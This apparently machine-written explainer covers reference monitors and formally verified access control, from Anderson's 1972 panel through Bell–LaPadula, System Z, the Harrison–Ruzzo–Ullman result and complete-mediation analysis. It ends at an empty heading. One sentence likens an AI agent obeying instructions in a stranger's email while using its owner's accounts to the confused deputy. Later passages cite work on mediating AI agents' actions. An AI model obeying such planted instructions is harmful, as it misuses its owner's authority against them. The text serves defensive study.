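# The reference monitor: building and verifying access control that can be proved correct

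## The reference monitor and the problem it was meant to solve

A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses, and refuses any attempt that the list does not cover. It belongs to access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Anderson (1972) described the idea for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* and set three requirements for any implementation. The mechanism must be tamperproof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The US Department of Defense later included the same requirements in its criteria for rating secure computers.

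### One computer, several clearances

The need for such a mechanism came from time-sharing. Earlier computers mostly ran jobs in batches, one user's program after another, and an operator could protect a secret job much as they would a secret document, by running it alone, taking away the tapes and clearing the machine. Time-sharing systems, which spread during the 1960s, kept several users' programs and data in main memory at once and switched the processor among them. Users sat at their own terminals, sometimes in other buildings, where neither the operators nor the other users could see them. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date the military's worry about computer security to the move to time-sharing.

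The Air Force wanted to save money by sharing computers. But it held information at four levels (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and many of its people weren't cleared for the higher ones. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes two cases. Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but on rare occasions had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle those missions on the same mainframe that uncleared staff used. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would apply to Top Secret data.

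In the second volume of the study, Anderson reported that the airlift and logistics commands each expected less than one percent of the data in their planned systems to be classified. Protecting that small fraction still restricted how everyone else could use the machines. Commands bought separate computers for separate applications, or ran classified work at night with the remote terminals disconnected. Some kept a terminal and its encryption equipment in a vault even though the terminal handled only unclassified work. Such practices added around 40 percent to the cost of an average system, or about $100 million a year across the Air Force, according to an estimate in the first volume.

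Another workaround was to clear every user for the most secret data on the machine. This removes the insider threat by definition, since every user is then cleared for everything. But it is expensive, and it was unworkable for systems where most users otherwise needed no clearance. The Air Force wanted an "open" system, meaning one where some users lack clearance for some of the data and users write and run their own programs. Either condition alone was enough to make the computers of 1972 unsafe.

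The main threat in an open system is what Anderson called the malicious user, someone with legitimate access to the computer who deliberately tries to get more out of it than he is entitled to. The term was chosen partly to avoid arguments about motive, because a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk pose the same technical problem. Guards, locks and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a machine, but they don't protect it from someone whose job is to use it. The more freely a user can program, the more dangerous he is. A user who can write arbitrary code can use the whole computer to attack it, while one who can only send queries to a database needs a flaw in the query program or a "trap door", a hidden entry point that an accomplice has planted there.

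Time-sharing systems had not solved this problem, because their designers had planned for accidents rather than attacks. The systems contained some form of memory protection to stop one user's faulty program from damaging another's. But a safeguard that accidents rarely defeat can still fail against an attacker who searches for the one odd combination of inputs that gets past it. MacKenzie and Pottinger recount that Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency had told designers at a 1967 conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile". He added that a system must block unauthorised reading as firmly as unauthorised writing, which much of the memory protection then on sale did not do.

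### From the Ware report to the Anderson panel

The Defense Department had already sought advice from a task force, whose findings Ware (1970) edited as *Security Controls for Computer Systems*. The task force foresaw users "ranging from uncleared to those with the highest clearance levels" working on one machine at the same time. Its report, classified until 1975, set out the threats and concluded that the technology of the time could not support an open system of this kind. Roger Schell was then an Air Force major at the Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts. In *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that Ware's group had "clearly identified the problem, but left it unresolved".

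Schell commissioned a second study in February 1972. Edward Glaser of Case Western Reserve University chaired the panel, with Anderson, a consultant, as his deputy. Both men had served on Ware's technical panel. Other members came from the National Security Agency, from companies that built defence systems, and from MITRE, the non-profit corporation that advised Schell's division. The panel met six times and finished in the autumn. MacKenzie and Pottinger credit Schell himself with the two ideas the report is remembered for, the reference monitor and the security kernel.

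### Why break-in tests could not settle the matter

"Tiger teams" of friendly attackers tested whether a system could withstand a malicious user by trying to break into it. As of 1972, Anderson knew of no team that had failed. After one successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system spent six months and 10 to 15 man-years repairing it, making more than 250 changes to the operating system. But a second exercise against the repaired system succeeded in less than one man-week. The panel estimated that breaking into an ordinary commercial system would generally cost an attacker less than $3,000, or about $8,000 if all the system's known flaws had been repaired.

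If a team had failed, however, its failure would have shown only that those people, with their training and time, did not find a way in. The panel said the security state of such a system would be "unknown". Schell, Downey and Popek (1973) described the defenders' disadvantage in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, working notes that members of Schell's Air Force division wrote between August and November 1972. Defenders must find every flaw because an attacker needs only one, so repairing known flaws hardly slows him as long as a usable one remains.

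Ware had already judged operating systems too large and complex for anyone to test every set of conditions that might arise. A planted trap door is even harder to find by testing, because its author can make it open only when a program has put an arbitrary number in a register, and a tester is very unlikely to hit on that number by luck. Even if testing found no holes, the result would hold only until the manufacturer's next update, because so much of a typical operating system ran with full privileges that any change to it might open a new hole.

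The panel found that in every successful attack in the tests, either the attacker's own program or the operating system acting on his behalf had referenced a program or data that he was not authorised to access. Anderson hypothesised from this that a mechanism that validates every reference would defeat the whole class of attack, including attacks that nobody had yet thought of.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

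Every reference has a subject and an object. The subject is the active entity that asks for access, such as a user or a running program. The object is what the subject asks to access, such as a file, a printer, a region of memory, or another program. A running program can be both, since it can ask for access itself and can also be started or stopped by another program.

An access matrix records who may do what. It has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each entry lists the permitted kinds of access. The panel took its example from a paper that G. S. Graham and Peter Denning had published earlier in 1972, and it acknowledged a wider debt to Butler Lampson's work on protection. For something like the Pentagon case, a small part of the matrix might look like this:

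| Subject | Top Secret data file | Modelling program | Printer in the secure room | Programmer's test job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | read, write | execute | write | none |
| Programmer | none | read, write, execute | none | start, stop |
| Machine operator | none | none | none | stop |

When the programmer's test job tries to open the data file, the mechanism looks in the programmer's row under that file, finds no entry, and refuses access. Rights also depend on the kind of access, so the analyst may run the modelling program but not alter it. A program has the rights of the user it is running for, and the panel insisted that this also apply to the operating system's own service routines when they act for a user. The matrix does not guarantee that its entries are sensible. Formal policy models are used to decide which entries a military system should contain.

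Writers often confuse the four terms that describe the machinery around the matrix. The reference monitor is the abstract idea that every reference by any subject to any object is checked against the authorised references. The reference validation mechanism ("the monitor" for short) is the hardware and software that implement this idea in a particular computer. Anyone who claims to have built a reference monitor is making a claim about this mechanism, which an attacker can attack and an evaluator can examine.

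The security kernel is the small core of an operating system that contains the software part of the monitor and some functions the monitor needs, such as the programs that update the list of authorisations. The first security kernels appeared soon after the report and were so prominent that the distinction between kernel and monitor blurred. Rushby, in *Brian Randell and Computer Security*, describes an orthodoxy around 1979 that equated the reference monitor with a custom-built operating system kernel. The original concept was broader. The panel thought that, in a system that only answers queries, an ordinary program interpreting each request might serve as the monitor.

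The trusted computing base, the widest of the four terms, came into use later. It means everything whose failure could break the security policy, including the monitor and all that the monitor relies on. For example, if a login program mistakes the programmer for the analyst, the monitor will correctly apply the analyst's row and give the programmer access to the Top Secret file. The login program therefore belongs to the trusted computing base even when it isn't part of the monitor. The Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, requires the trusted computing base of a system in the high class B3 to satisfy the reference monitor requirements itself, according to the summary in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

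### The three requirements

The requirements apply to the reference validation mechanism, which is the implementation of the reference monitor. Anderson's first requirement is that the mechanism "must be tamper proof", because if an attacker can alter it, its decisions cannot be trusted and it cannot provide security. The second volume extends this requirement to alteration by hand as well as by program.

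The second requirement is that the mechanism "must always be invoked". Designers are often tempted to exempt some trusted group of programs from checking, usually for speed. The panel did not forbid this outright, but it pointed out that programs that run unchecked become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely. Because each exemption enlarges the monitor in this way, someone judging a design can list everything that can reach an object without a check and add its size to the size of the monitor.

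Third, the mechanism must be "small enough" for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". The monitor is the system's security mechanism, so somebody has to be able to establish that it works correctly in all cases and that nothing bypasses it. Otherwise, in the panel's view, there is no basis for certifying the system. Small size helps only by making it possible to determine whether the other two requirements hold, which the break-in tests had failed to do.

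The report gives no figure for how small the mechanism must be, and its wording describes two different standards. In one passage of the second volume, Anderson asked for a mechanism small enough to be tested, "exhaustively if necessary". In another, he equated the requirement with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Exhaustive testing means running every case, and the number of cases grows so quickly with program size that the method suits only very small programs. A proof covers all the cases by reasoning about them together, but it first needs an exact statement of what "correct" means. The panel wanted both the statement and the proof, so it asked for a formal model of a secure system, a proof that the model is secure, and then a demonstration that the finished system corresponds to the model.

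Schell and colleagues listed the same three principles under the names complete mediation, isolation and simplicity. They were more hopeful about testing, because they expected a simple kernel to have so few primitive functions that testers could check them one by one. They also saw a practical benefit that the panel only implied. If security depends only on the kernel, most changes to the rest of the system don't affect security, so routine maintenance no longer requires recertifying the whole system.

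### A test case: the HIS 635 under GCOS III

Anderson applied the requirements to a machine the Air Force knew well, the Honeywell HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware had a mechanism that resembled a reference monitor. A bounds register held the limits of the memory assigned to the running program, and the processor blocked any attempt by a user's program to reach outside them. For a program that only computed on its own data, this mechanism checked every reference.

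Programs also need to read files and print results, and to do this a user's program had to call the GCOS III supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system. When the supervisor works for a user, it is in effect an extension of that user, so its references should face the same limits as the user's. But most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, a processor mode that suspends bounds checking. The design therefore failed the second requirement, because the mechanism was not always invoked.

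GCOS III could be defended by counting the supervisor, as well as the bounds register, as part of the monitor. Every reference would then pass through the monitor, but the design would fail the third requirement, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far more than anyone could analyse completely. On the first requirement, the panel thought the number of successful penetrations of GCOS III was comment enough. It held that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

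In the second volume, Anderson explained that the ordinary two-state processor pushed designers towards this mistake, so it was not a simple oversight by Honeywell. The supervisor needs access to all of memory for some of its work, and such a processor can only grant that access in full or not at all. Even a routine that only copies a few words into a user's area must enter the privileged state. In most systems the routine also could not identify its caller, so it could not check whether the request was proper.

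An appendix to the same volume describes an attack on an HIS 635 whose operators knew that unrestricted programming was dangerous. They had taken assembly language away from users at terminals, leaving them BASIC and a version of FORTRAN without file handling or subroutines. The penetrators found that FORTRAN's assigned GO TO statement would jump to a location given by any integer variable. They filled an array with numbers that were also valid machine instructions and jumped to it, which let them run any code they liked.

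Their code then asked the file system to look up users called 0, 1, 2 and so on. No such users existed, but the supervisor had to check by reading the relevant part of the system's master catalogue, which held the real users' names and passwords. It read this part into a buffer in the caller's memory, returned an error message, and did not clear the buffer. The penetrators copied out the passwords and could then pose as any user, and the attack left no trace.

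The bounds register worked correctly throughout. The attacking program read only its own memory, where the supervisor, running unchecked on the program's behalf, had put the passwords. Clearing the buffer would have stopped this attack, but the repaired system had already received 250 patches of that sort. A monitor that applied the user's own rights to the supervisor's work on his behalf would never have delivered the catalogue.

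The panel looked for a remedy in computers such as Honeywell's Multics machine, whose hardware checks each reference against a "descriptor", a short record of what the running program may do to a given object. The hardware can apply the same check to most of the operating system. The remaining part, which sets up and maintains the descriptors, would be considerably smaller than a whole supervisor, and the panel hoped it would be small enough to certify.

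### What the concept leaves out

The panel stated explicitly that a reference monitor addresses one threat, a malicious user on a system that people can program. It assumes that the system correctly identifies every user at all times, that the computer, terminals, tapes and disks are physically protected, and that the communication lines between users and the machine are protected too. Anderson believed that existing techniques could meet all of these requirements.

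The concept also assumes that the hardware works. This did not much worry the panel, which remarked that faults on large shared systems had affected security in only a few isolated incidents. Ware's task force had been more worried, warning that a temporary hardware fault could silently disable a software safeguard. It said designers should add internal checks to confirm that the protection was still operating, while bearing in mind that the safeguard and its check might fail together. The panel's experience came mostly from accidental faults, so it is weak evidence about faults that an attacker might deliberately cause.

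The monitor must also be built in a way that keeps trap doors out of its code. A trap door defeats the monitor whether a programmer writes it or a compiler inserts it while translating source code that has none. The panel therefore wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment, using compilers that were either certified or had their output checked independently.

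Schell and colleagues also limited their design to simple rules about reading, writing and executing. They excluded any problem that required understanding how someone would use the information, such as inference, where a user works out a secret from facts he is allowed to see. The matrix also cannot prevent an analyst who is authorised to open a Top Secret file from memorising it and repeating it to a friend.

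## Writing down the access policy

A monitor can only be correct relative to a statement of which accesses are allowed. The access matrix is such a statement for a single moment, but it changes whenever people create files, share them or gain clearances. A policy therefore has to cover every matrix the system might reach and the commands that lead from one to the next. Anderson's panel had asked for a formal model of a secure system. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, began the model that became the usual basis for verifying military systems.

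### States, levels and two users

The original reports use an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the model as a state machine, which is easier to follow. If subject *u* issues command *c* in state *s*, a function next(*s*, *u*, *c*) gives the new state, and another function gives the output that *u* sees. A state is reachable if some sequence of commands leads to it from the initial state.

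Each state records the contents of the objects. Separately, it records their protection, which consists of the kinds of access each subject currently has to each object, and everyone's security level. Bell and LaPadula modelled only the protection part. They assumed that a command can only look at or change objects to which the protection state gives its user access, which Rushby calls the Object Monitor Assumption. This amounts to assuming a working reference monitor, so anything proved in the model holds for a real machine only if its monitor checks every access.

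Suppose a system has two users, Sarah and Umar, and two files, *plan* and *menu*. Sarah has a Secret clearance and Umar has none, so his level is Unclassified. *Plan* is Secret and *menu* is Unclassified. The formula *a* ≥ *b*, read "*a* dominates *b*", means that someone cleared to level *a* may see information at level *b*. Secret dominates Unclassified, and each level dominates itself. Real levels can also include need-to-know compartments, so sometimes neither of two levels dominates the other.

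A user also has a current level, which she can set anywhere up to her clearance. Sarah can work at Secret in the morning and at Unclassified in the afternoon.

The model has two basic kinds of access, observing an object and altering it. "Read" means observing only, "append" means altering only, and "write" means both. The model also has "execute", which involves neither. Rushby points out that on ordinary hardware, the results of running a program reveal something about its contents. Someone applying the model to a real machine should therefore count permission to run a file as permission to observe it.

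### No reading up, no writing down

A state is secure if it meets three conditions. In the formulas, *s* is a subject, *o* is an object, class(*o*) is the object's level, and *M* is the access matrix.

- **Simple security (no reading up).** If *s* can observe *o*, then clearance(*s*) ≥ class(*o*).
- **The star property (no writing down).** If *s* can alter *o*, then class(*o*) ≥ current(*s*). If *s* can observe *o*, then current(*s*) ≥ class(*o*).
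- **Discretionary security.** If *s* has access of kind *x* to *o*, then *x* is in *M*[*s*, *o*].

The first two conditions set the most that anyone can have:

| Subject | *plan* (Secret) | *menu* (Unclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah, working at Secret | read, append, write | read |
| Sarah, working at Unclassified | append | read, append, write |
| Umar | append | read, append, write |

The matrix can allow less than the level rules permit, but never more. The level rules let Umar add text to a Secret file that he cannot read, because they protect secrecy, not accuracy. If his additions would do harm, the matrix has to withhold that right.

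The star property guards against programs rather than disloyal users. Suppose Umar writes a calendar program with a hidden routine (a Trojan horse), and Sarah runs it while working at Secret. The program has her rights, so simple security lets it open *plan*. Without another rule to prevent it, the program could copy *plan* into *menu*, and Umar could read the copy. The star property prevents this by forbidding any program running at Secret to alter *menu*. More generally, if a subject can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the altered object's level must dominate the subject's current level, which must dominate the observed object's level. A direct copy can then only stay at the same level or move up.

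Some programs have to move information to a lower classification level, for instance to release a document that an officer has declassified, so the model exempts a list of "trusted subjects" from the star property. Bell (1988) says in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* that the exemption came out of difficulties with an early MITRE prototype, for which the original rule had been too simple. Every trusted subject belongs to the trusted computing base, so an evaluator should ask for the list.

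### The induction argument

In the model, a system is secure if every reachable state is secure. There are too many reachable states to check one at a time, so the designer uses induction. The designer first shows that the initial state is secure, which is easy if nobody yet has access to anything, and then that each command, applied to any secure state, produces another secure state. It follows that every reachable state is secure.

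A command can make a secure state insecure either by adding an access that breaks one of the conditions, or by changing the levels or the matrix so that an existing access breaks one. Bell and LaPadula proved in their Basic Security Theorem that a system stays secure if it starts secure and its commands never do either. They applied this approach to 11 commands modelled on those of Multics.

Three requests show how the commands work. Umar asks to read *plan*. The command checks whether Unclassified ≥ Secret. It isn't, so the command leaves the state unchanged. Sarah, working at Secret, makes the same request and passes the check, so the command records her read access. She then asks to switch to Unclassified so that she can edit *menu*. The command checks her existing accesses against the new level and refuses, because she would be observing a Secret file while working at Unclassified. Once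 she gives up her access to *plan*, the switch succeeds.

The induction reduces the work from checking an unlimited number of states to checking 11 commands. Each command can be examined by hand or, as in later projects, with a machine-checked proof. The induction cannot show that the three conditions were the right ones.

### System Z

John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory showed in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) that the theorem is not a reason to trust the model, although some people in the field had treated it as one. He reversed the star property so that subjects could write secrets into lower-level files, then proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The proof needs only a sequence of states and some condition for each state to meet, so it works equally well for a bad condition.

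McLean (1987) went further in *Reasoning About Security Models* with "System Z", an example that satisfies Bell and LaPadula's own conditions. The system starts in a secure state and has one command. When any subject asks for any access to any object, the system lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix, and grants the access.

In the running example, Umar asks to read *plan*. System Z relabels *plan* as Unclassified, lowers Sarah's level too, adds "read" to Umar's entry and opens the file. In the new state, Umar's clearance dominates the file's level, nobody is writing down, and the matrix allows the access. This state and every later one are secure, so System Z meets the model's definition of a secure system even though it gives every user access to everything.

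One defence was that the model implicitly included "tranquility", the principle that levels don't change. McLean answered that the 1976 version of the model never mentioned it, that one of the 11 Multics commands existed to change an object's level, and that a system that never allowed such changes would be too confining to use. Others argued that the 11 commands were part of the definition, but Bell and LaPadula had presented them as "one specific solution" among many. McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict the transitions between states as well as the states.

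He then tried to write such a definition. It forbids a command from changing levels and granting access in the same step, which rules out System Z as he described it. But it would still let a system lower the level of *plan* while nobody had the file open, then give Umar access in the next step. McLean acknowledged that allowing this could lead to breaches, and suggested that each application might need its own definition of security.

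Bell replied that the model was an abstraction, like Newton's model of the solar system, and deliberately covered only three aspects of what people mean by "secure". A designer who doesn't want System Z's command can leave it out, or add tranquility as a condition. Bell distinguished a strong form of tranquility, in which objects' levels never change after the start, from a weak form, in which they change only when an authorised subject explicitly asks. He noted that the first volume, from 1973, had included the strong form.

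He added that a designer might want the command. Soldiers acting as forward observers could carry a computer that has to destroy its secrets if the enemy is about to capture it. When ordered, the computer overwrites every file and then marks them all Unclassified. Because the model doesn't represent the contents of files, it represents this only as a command that downgrades everything. According to Bell, many approved systems had such a function.

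Bell agreed with McLean that System Z meets the definition. His example is a good reason not to ban mass downgrading, but it also supports McLean's main point, because the model does not distinguish the wiped computer from one whose secrets have just been published. Rushby found the same gap in the original Multics command for changing an object's level. It includes a check that stops untrusted subjects from downgrading anything. The definition of security doesn't require this check, yet Rushby calls it "utterly essential" to real security. So a claim that a product "satisfies Bell–LaPadula" means little until someone has read the commands that change levels and found out who may use them.

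The command that changes a user's current level can leak information even if it looks sensible. Rushby describes such an attack, which he credits to P. S. Tasker of MITRE. A Trojan horse working at Secret reads *plan*, then encodes its contents by opening some Unclassified files for reading (1) and leaving others closed (0). It gives up its access to *plan*, drops to Unclassified, checks which files it still has open, and writes the recovered message into *menu*. With eight files, it can transfer one character at a time. Every state along the way is secure, but the open and closed files form a covert channel, which evaluators have to look for separately.

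### Whether a right can leak

Besides levels, the policy includes an access matrix, which changes as users give rights to one another. An owner who is about to share a file would like to know who else could eventually get access to it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied that question for matrices in general in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

In their model, a command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells of the matrix and, if they are, carries out a short list of changes. There are six possible changes: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A command for sharing a file might look like this:

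> share(*owner*, *friend*, *file*): if "own" is in *M*[*owner*, *file*], then enter "read" into *M*[*friend*, *file*].

Suppose Sarah owns *menu* and uses this command to let Umar read it. Umar isn't the owner, so he can't use it to pass the right on. But if the system also has a command that lets any reader add another reader, the right can spread to everyone. A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that didn't contain it. The test is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, ends in a leak. Sarah could always share the file again, so the test is informative only if she first removes herself, and anyone else she trusts, from the matrix.

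With two commands the answer is obvious, but Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every set of commands and every starting matrix. To prove this, they built a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, out of access rights. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states.

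Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has the right X to itself. The subject under the head also has a right named after the machine's current internal state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new ones in the proper places. When the head runs past the end of the used tape, a command creates another subject. The right named after the machine's final state can leak exactly when the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this happens, no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether a right can leak. Even for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm can decide this for every starting matrix.

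The question is decidable for some restricted systems, such as those in which each command makes only one change. Such a command cannot create an object and give anyone rights to it in the same step, so new objects start out indistinguishable, and this limits how many steps the shortest leak can need. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects a mistake in this part of the 1976 paper, which had ignored commands that delete rights, but the conclusion stands. The restriction is too severe for practical use because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two changes.

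The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the matrix then has only finitely many possible contents. Every real computer has a limit of this kind. But Harrison and colleagues showed that this restricted problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

A more useful approach is to design the commands so that the question is easy to answer. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* records that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the system's size. Some systems are also simple enough to settle by inspection. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, nobody has the "read" right at the start, and the only command that grants it requires the giver to have it already, so nobody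 can ever gain it.

Harrison and colleagues noted that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe despite the theorem. But the theorem does mean that a designer who adds flexible sharing commands may be unable to tell users what sharing will lead to. Bell and LaPadula's level rules limit the damage. If the right to read *plan* spreads to Umar's row, simple security still prevents him from reading the file, provided nobody can lower its level. The rules give no such protection when the user and the file are at the same level.

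### What a monitor can enforce by watching

The leak question is about what might happen in the future, but a monitor can observe only what has happened so far in the current run. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when its next step would violate the policy. Reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls are all mechanisms of this kind.

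Three restrictions follow from the way the mechanism works. It must evaluate each run on its own, because it observes no others. It must reject a run whose beginning violates the policy, even if later steps could make up for the violation, because the program might stop before reaching them. And it must be able to reject any bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that can be enforced under these restrictions is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. Formally, whenever a run violates the policy, there is some number *i* such that every run with the same first *i* steps violates it too.

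Access control fits this definition, since the bad event is an attempted access that isn't allowed. So do some rules that depend on history. Schneider's example is a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and stops the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The rule is easy to write down but harder to apply, because the designer has to find every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

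A rule that judges each run separately cannot capture information flow, because a leak shows up only in the difference between runs and a monitor observes only one run. Suppose *plan* contains either "attack" or "wait", and a spy program working for Sarah writes "soup" into *menu* for "attack" and "fish" for "wait". Its first run could equally come from a harmless program that always writes "soup", and its second from a harmless program that always writes "fish". A monitor that accepts every run of both harmless programs must therefore accept every run of the spy program.

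In practice, monitors that are supposed to stop information flow enforce a stricter rule, which is a safety property. In Bell and LaPadula's model, this rule is the star property. It stops all three programs from altering *menu* while they work at Secret, even though only one of them is a spy. Tasker's attack showed that even a rule this strict can miss a route that the model doesn't treat as writing.

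A monitor that can only stop programs also cannot enforce some promises about availability. "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, the printer might still become free. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after it stops a program. Schneider notes that the limit becomes enforceable if it is counted in the program's own steps. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, but not all of them.

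Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor stopped the program or replaced a forbidden step with an acceptable one. In *Edit Automata*, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also hold steps back and release them later. An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others.

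A shop's policy might require each payment to be followed by delivery. A run that ends just after the payment violates the policy, but the same run continued to delivery satisfies it, so the policy isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must either forbid the payment or risk leaving it without a delivery. An edit automaton can suppress the payment, wait until the program tries to deliver, and then insert the payment just before the delivery. If the program never tries to deliver, no payment takes effect.

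This trick works only if the program can continue without the real result of the suppressed action. A monitor can delay a payment order, but it can't delay reading a file if the program needs the contents to decide what to do next. Edit automata still check one run at a time, so they don't solve the problem of the spy program.

### The confused deputy

A policy can go wrong even when every entry in the matrix is sensible and the monitor checks every access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system let the compiler write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

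Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file. He wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler open it. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for two parties. It was supposed to use its own authority for the statistics and the customer's for the output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the operating system had no way to determine which authority should apply. An AI agent is in much the same position when it follows instructions in a stranger's email while using its owner's accounts.

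Anderson's panel wanted a program to have only the rights of the user it was running for. That rule would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. The compiler could instead check the customer's rights before opening each file, but then every program that works for others would need its own access checks and would become part of the trusted computing base.

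Hardy's remedy was capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it in a particular way. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler writes the output using that capability and the statistics using its own. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

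Capabilities and access lists can record the same matrix. As Harrison and colleagues observed, a row of the matrix is like a list of one subject's capabilities, and a column is like the access list of one object. With access lists, a program requests access by naming an object, and the system looks for any authority that would allow it, whereas with capabilities the program has to present the particular authority it means to use.

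A program can still carelessly use its own capability where it should have used the customer's. Capabilities that programs can freely copy also raise again the question of where a right may spread, and they can undermine the star property, as Earl Boebert pointed out in 1984. Umar could store a capability for writing to *menu* inside *menu* itself. A Trojan horse working for Sarah at Secret is allowed to read *menu*, so it could pick up the capability and use it to write the contents of *plan* down to *menu*. To prevent this, the monitor has to compare levels when a program obtains or uses a capability, rather than treat possession of the token as sufficient.

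## Checking that every access passes through the monitor

A policy restricts only the accesses that the monitor checks. Bell and LaPadula's model assumes that the monitor checks them all. GCOS III exposed its passwords because its supervisor was exempt from the checks. Anderson's second requirement is complete mediation, which means that no access reaches an object without passing through the monitor. This must hold for every path through a system, including paths that nobody takes in ordinary use, so watching a monitor refuse a few forbidden requests is weak evidence for it.

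### How to look for an unchecked path

To check that every access passes through the monitor, an evaluator first lists the objects that the policy protects and every operation that can reach them. The evaluator then finds where the system checks each operation and shows that no path leads to an operation without going through its check.

On a large system even the first two steps are hard. The Linux kernel, the privileged core of that operating system, spreads its data over many internal structures, and any function in the kernel may access them. In *Maintaining the Correctness of the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Jaeger, Zhang and Edwards (2002) reduced the problem by looking for a "mediation interface", a limited set of operations that controls access to everything else. They chose operations on about a dozen kinds of data, including files, running programs, network sockets and shared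 memory. If all access to sensitive data goes through this interface, an analyst has to examine only the interface. The researchers relied on this condition but did not prove it.

*Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) gives a more detailed method for carrying out the last two steps on source code. For each variable that holds a protected object, the analyst finds the function that first sets the variable, the functions that operate on it, and the function that checks it. Inside the checking function, every operation must come after the check. The variable must not receive a different object after the check, and if it does, the analysis starts again from that point. Every chain of function calls from the function that sets the variable to a function that operates on it must contain a check.

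The monitor must also check the right permissions. Deleting a file in Linux requires permission to search the file's directory, to write to it and to remove files from it. A code path that checks only the write permission still passes the test for complete mediation, because some check occurs. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, complete authorisation, which requires a check of every permission the operation needs.

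Whoever does this work should keep the resulting list, because an evaluator will want it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, has a good example. Its table lists, for each kind of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a server, the checked entry points and a test of whether they can be bypassed. The design offers no guarantee for routes that a deployment leaves out of the table.

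### Where a check can sit

A designer would like every request to pass through a single place. But places with fewer entrances tend to have less information available about the request.

| Place of the check | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware address translation | Covers every memory reference a program makes, at high speed | Works with addresses, not files or users |
| System-call boundary | One entrance for nearly all requests to the kernel | Has only names and numbers, because the kernel hasn't yet found the objects |
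| Hooks inside the kernel | Apply to the object that the kernel is about to use | Hundreds of locations, any of which a developer can miss |
| Language runtime | Can give different rights to different code in one program | Checks spread through all the libraries |
| Network proxy | Runs outside the program it controls | Covers only what crosses the network |

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file. Jaeger and colleagues called the system-call interface "a nice mediation point" because, in the Linux of 2002, all the kernel's sensitive operations lay behind it. But a check placed there has to work out which file a name refers to, and the kernel then has to do the same. This takes extra time, and the two answers may differ.

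A hook is a call from the kernel to a separate security module, placed just before the operation it guards. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks the file up, tests for errors, applies the ordinary Linux permissions and then calls the hook. The kernel accesses the file only if the module allows it. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002), by the framework's designers, explains that the hook is placed there because the full context of the request is available. The module cannot grant access that the ordinary permissions deny. Later builders have often chosen kernel hooks too. *Threadbox* (2025), a sandbox that restricts parts of a program, uses them instead of intercepting system calls with a debugging facility, which its developers considered too slow.

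A network proxy can check all outgoing traffic only if the operating system blocks every other way out. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares this arrangement with checks that developers wrap around an AI agent's individual tools, where one forgotten wrapper silently lets an action through. Forcing all traffic through the proxy removes that risk for the network, but files and shared memory still need their own controls.

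### Time of check and time of use

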